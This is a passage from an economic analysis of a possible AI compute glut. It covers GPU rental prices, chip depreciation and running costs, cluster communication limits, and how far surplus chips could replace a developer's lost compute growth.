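| B200 | $9.95 | $9.07 | −9% |
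| B300 | $14.30 | $10.87 | −24% |

SpaceX, which rents out AI data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its largest customers pay, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

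These are falls from very high prices, though. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that in early December the B200 still rented for 40% more than three months earlier, and that this rent would cover the cost of the chip in about nine months. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that over 2026 as a whole, chip rents rose while the price of AI output fell. Developers were therefore paying more for compute and earning less from each unit of output.

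### Who would have to sell

The most likely forced sellers are the indebted companies that rent out chips. Some AI start-ups are also trying to sublet servers. Brokers told The Information that these start-ups had rented more than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

Several things could delay a fire sale. According to 中财网, Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. The guarantees could keep some of those customers solvent and shift part of the loss to Nvidia. In SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), the analyst Dave Vellante argues that shortages of memory, networking and powered sites also delay the discovery of a surplus. Chips without a powered site would be cheap but unusable for training until they had one.

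Long contracts limit who benefits when rents fall. AI developers rent much of their capacity for four or five years at a fixed price. Suppose a developer has contracts for 100 chips at $9 an hour each, and the market rent drops to $3. If its budget falls by 31%, from $900 an hour to $621, it can't pay for all the chips it has contracted. A rival with the same reduced budget and no contracts could rent 207 chips. Lower rents help developers with spare cash and few commitments, and those that can renegotiate.

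### How long a chip lasts

Estimates of a chip's useful life range from three years to more than six. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that owners expect AI data centres to last perhaps three to five years. Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

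Rents support the longer estimates, at least in a boom. Under Cottier and colleagues' rule, hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, so it would be worth 37% of its original value after three years. But in April 2026, a one-year H100 contract cost 79% of what it had three years earlier. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the original price, in some cases until 2028. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted price of chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, but companies were still offering them.

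This evidence doesn't show how many chips failed, since a failed chip has no rental price. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, says AI workloads wear chips out quickly. The high rents also reflect a shortage that a bust would end.

The depreciation schedule an owner chooses for a chip can affect whether the owner has to sell it, though it doesn't affect how long the chip works. A $30,000 chip has a book value of $20,000 after two years if it is depreciated over six years, and $10,000 if it is depreciated over three. If the resale price drops to $6,000, the owner using the six-year schedule has a $14,000 loss to report, compared with $4,000 on the three-year schedule, and lenders who relied on the higher book value may demand repayment.

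### When a free chip costs too much to run

As with a memory factory in a glut, a chip that is already paid for is worth running at any rent above its running cost. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the maximum power of Nvidia's DGX H200 server, which holds eight chips, at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. Epoch AI's cost model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that average power use is 71% of capacity. Electricity for one H200 then costs

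1.275 × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8.34 = 8.6 cents an hour

Maintenance, staff and taxes add to this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the running costs of a one-gigawatt data centre at $0.9 billion a year, which is about 13 cents an hour for each H200.

The floor is higher if the owner also has to pay for the space. Epoch AI's figures imply that about $14 billion of the $38 billion needed to build such a data centre goes on buildings, power equipment and other long-lived items. Spread over their lifetimes, these cost about $1.8 billion a year and raise the total to 39 cents per chip-hour. SpaceX's $5 asking price for H200s is 13 times that, so rents could fall a long way before owners switched these chips off.

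Newer chips eventually make an old one uneconomic even if it is free, because they do more computing with the same power. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Ben Cottier*, a list of that researcher's work. Computing per unit of power has therefore grown by a factor of roughly 1.43 a year:

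2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) = 1.43

A new one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year including its chips, compared with $0.9 billion to run one that is already paid for. New chips must therefore do 9.4 times as much computing per unit of power before it is cheaper to build than to run free old chips. At a factor of 1.43 a year, that takes

ln 9.4 ÷ ln 1.43 = 6.3 years

The answer depends on what the old chip competes with.

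| Alternative to running a free old chip | Efficiency advantage needed | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| New data centre at full cost | 9.4 times | 6.3 |
| New data centre, with servers and networking at half price | 6.2 times | 5.1 |
| New data centre at full cost, if the old chip must also pay for its space | 3.1 times | 3.2 |
| A newer surplus chip, also free | Any advantage | 0 |

These years start when the chip's generation is released, so a chip that is three years old when a bust begins might have only three useful years left, or none if space is scarce.

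The last row matters most in a severe glut. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needs of all AI chips in January 2026 at just over 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.67 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, roughly half what an H200 needs. If there were enough surplus chips of average efficiency to meet all demand, rents could fall to about 7 cents for the work an H200 does in an hour. An H200 costs 13 cents an hour to run, so its owner would switch it off, and fewer old chips would be worth counting as the glut deepened.

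### One large cluster and many small ones

Ten clusters of 10,000 chips are less useful for a single training run than one cluster of 100,000. During training, groups of chips process different batches of data and then combine their corrections to the model before the next step, so one late group delays all the others.

If a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes 16 bits, two sites have to exchange 16 terabits at every step. A link that carries 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds to do this. If the computing takes 20 seconds, the chips are idle for 44% of the time. A link ten times as fast would cut that to about 7%. Developers can overlap the exchange with computing or combine corrections less often, but this complicates the run and can make training less effective. Mixing old and new chips causes similar delays unless engineers carefully divide the work between the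 chips.

Communication delays and mismatched chips also made it hard for SpaceX to link its Colossus 1 data centre to its own other sites, and it rented the data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). The chips were evidently still valuable, but SpaceX could not easily combine them with its existing cluster.

The number of chips needed is itself becoming a bigger obstacle. The think tank IFP expects the largest clusters to grow from about 100,000 chips to nearly a million by 2030, and says developers will soon be unable to make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer. It also expects the largest clusters to span several sites, so developers have strong reasons to solve the communication problems anyway.

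Scattered chips can still help indirectly, because serving customers and running small experiments rarely require one huge cluster. In the earlier example, a developer used 15 of its 100 units of compute for its largest training run. If it rented 15 units of scattered chips and moved other work onto them, it could double the size of that run, provided the freed capacity was in its main cluster.

### Fibre, steel plants and empty sites

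Optimists compare an AI bust to the telecom crash, when buyers acquired bankrupt fibre networks for a fraction of their original cost. Transformer interviewed several academics about whether AI data centres would benefit later buyers in a similar way.

Greenstein is doubtful because AI chips suit only a narrow range of work and many of the sites are in remote places with cheap land and power, far from the users that ordinary data centres serve. "A GPU-based data center is not good for much else," he says. These limits are a serious problem for investors and anyone hoping to convert the sites to other uses, but less so for AI developers, who would use the chips for AI. Distance also matters less to them. A reader of the article replied that a signal can cross the United States and back in under a tenth of a second, a delay few chatbot users would notice.

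Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, thinks it is wrong in principle to compare AI data centres with railways and fibre. Railways and fibre opened up markets to other businesses, whereas an AI data centre is production capacity, more like a very expensive steel plant. If so, a glut of chips might do little for the wider economy. But a steel plant can keep making steel under a new owner, so a surviving developer might still train models on a failed rival's chips.

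Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, is more hopeful that what the boom builds "will be worth something to someone in the longer term". The sites have the strongest case for lasting value. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein's estimate that mechanical and electrical systems make up almost a third of a data centre's cost. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* describes how Google turned an old mill into a data centre because the mill already had a power connection, pumps, pipes and access to water. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that new power plants and long-distance transmission lines could find other customers, though much of the local equipment probably would not.

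The sites are like telecom ducts, and the chips are like multiplexers. A developer that buys an empty site with power saves about two years of construction and can fill it with current chips. That saving could still matter after any surplus chips have lost their value.

Transformer also gives the reply to the sceptics, which is that companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute at "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their research. Kshirsagar agrees that the strongest companies would benefit most, but for a different reason. He thinks three-year-old chips at fire-sale prices would not help newcomers challenge the large technology companies, because those companies can afford the latest hardware. Both views suggest that ownership would become more concentrated, and Kshirsagar's also suggests that the strongest companies may not want many old chips at any price.

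### How much lost growth surplus chips could replace

A strong developer could replace part of its lost growth in compute by taking over other companies' chips. Suppose it owns 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and acquires 5 of the 10 units owned by failing companies. Suppose also that spending falls by 31% and stays at that level, price-performance improves by 49% a year, and the developer keeps its 20% share before counting the acquired chips. The 5 acquired units would then replace the following shares of its lost compute.

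| Year | Loss if spending would have grown 68% a year | Share replaced | Loss if spending would have stayed flat | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 28% | 5.4 | 93% |
| 2 | 74.2 | 7% | 13.8 | 36% |
| 3 | 234.4 | 2% | 26.0 | 19% |

The size of the surplus is a guess, and doubling it would double every share. So far there is little sign of a surplus that large. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up equal a third of 1% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, and that total has grown since.

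The shares are also upper limits for a given surplus, because they are based on every chip being put to use for three years. Cheap old chips would also compete with new ones, as used multiplexers did in 2001, so a developer that rents surplus chips could buy fewer new ones.

Surplus chips replace none of the compute growth that the world as a whole loses in a bust, but they could replace some of it for one well-funded developer. If the boom would otherwise have continued, a reasonable estimate is about a quarter of the developer's lost growth in the first year and less than a tenth in the second. The share could be much larger if spending was about to level off anyway.
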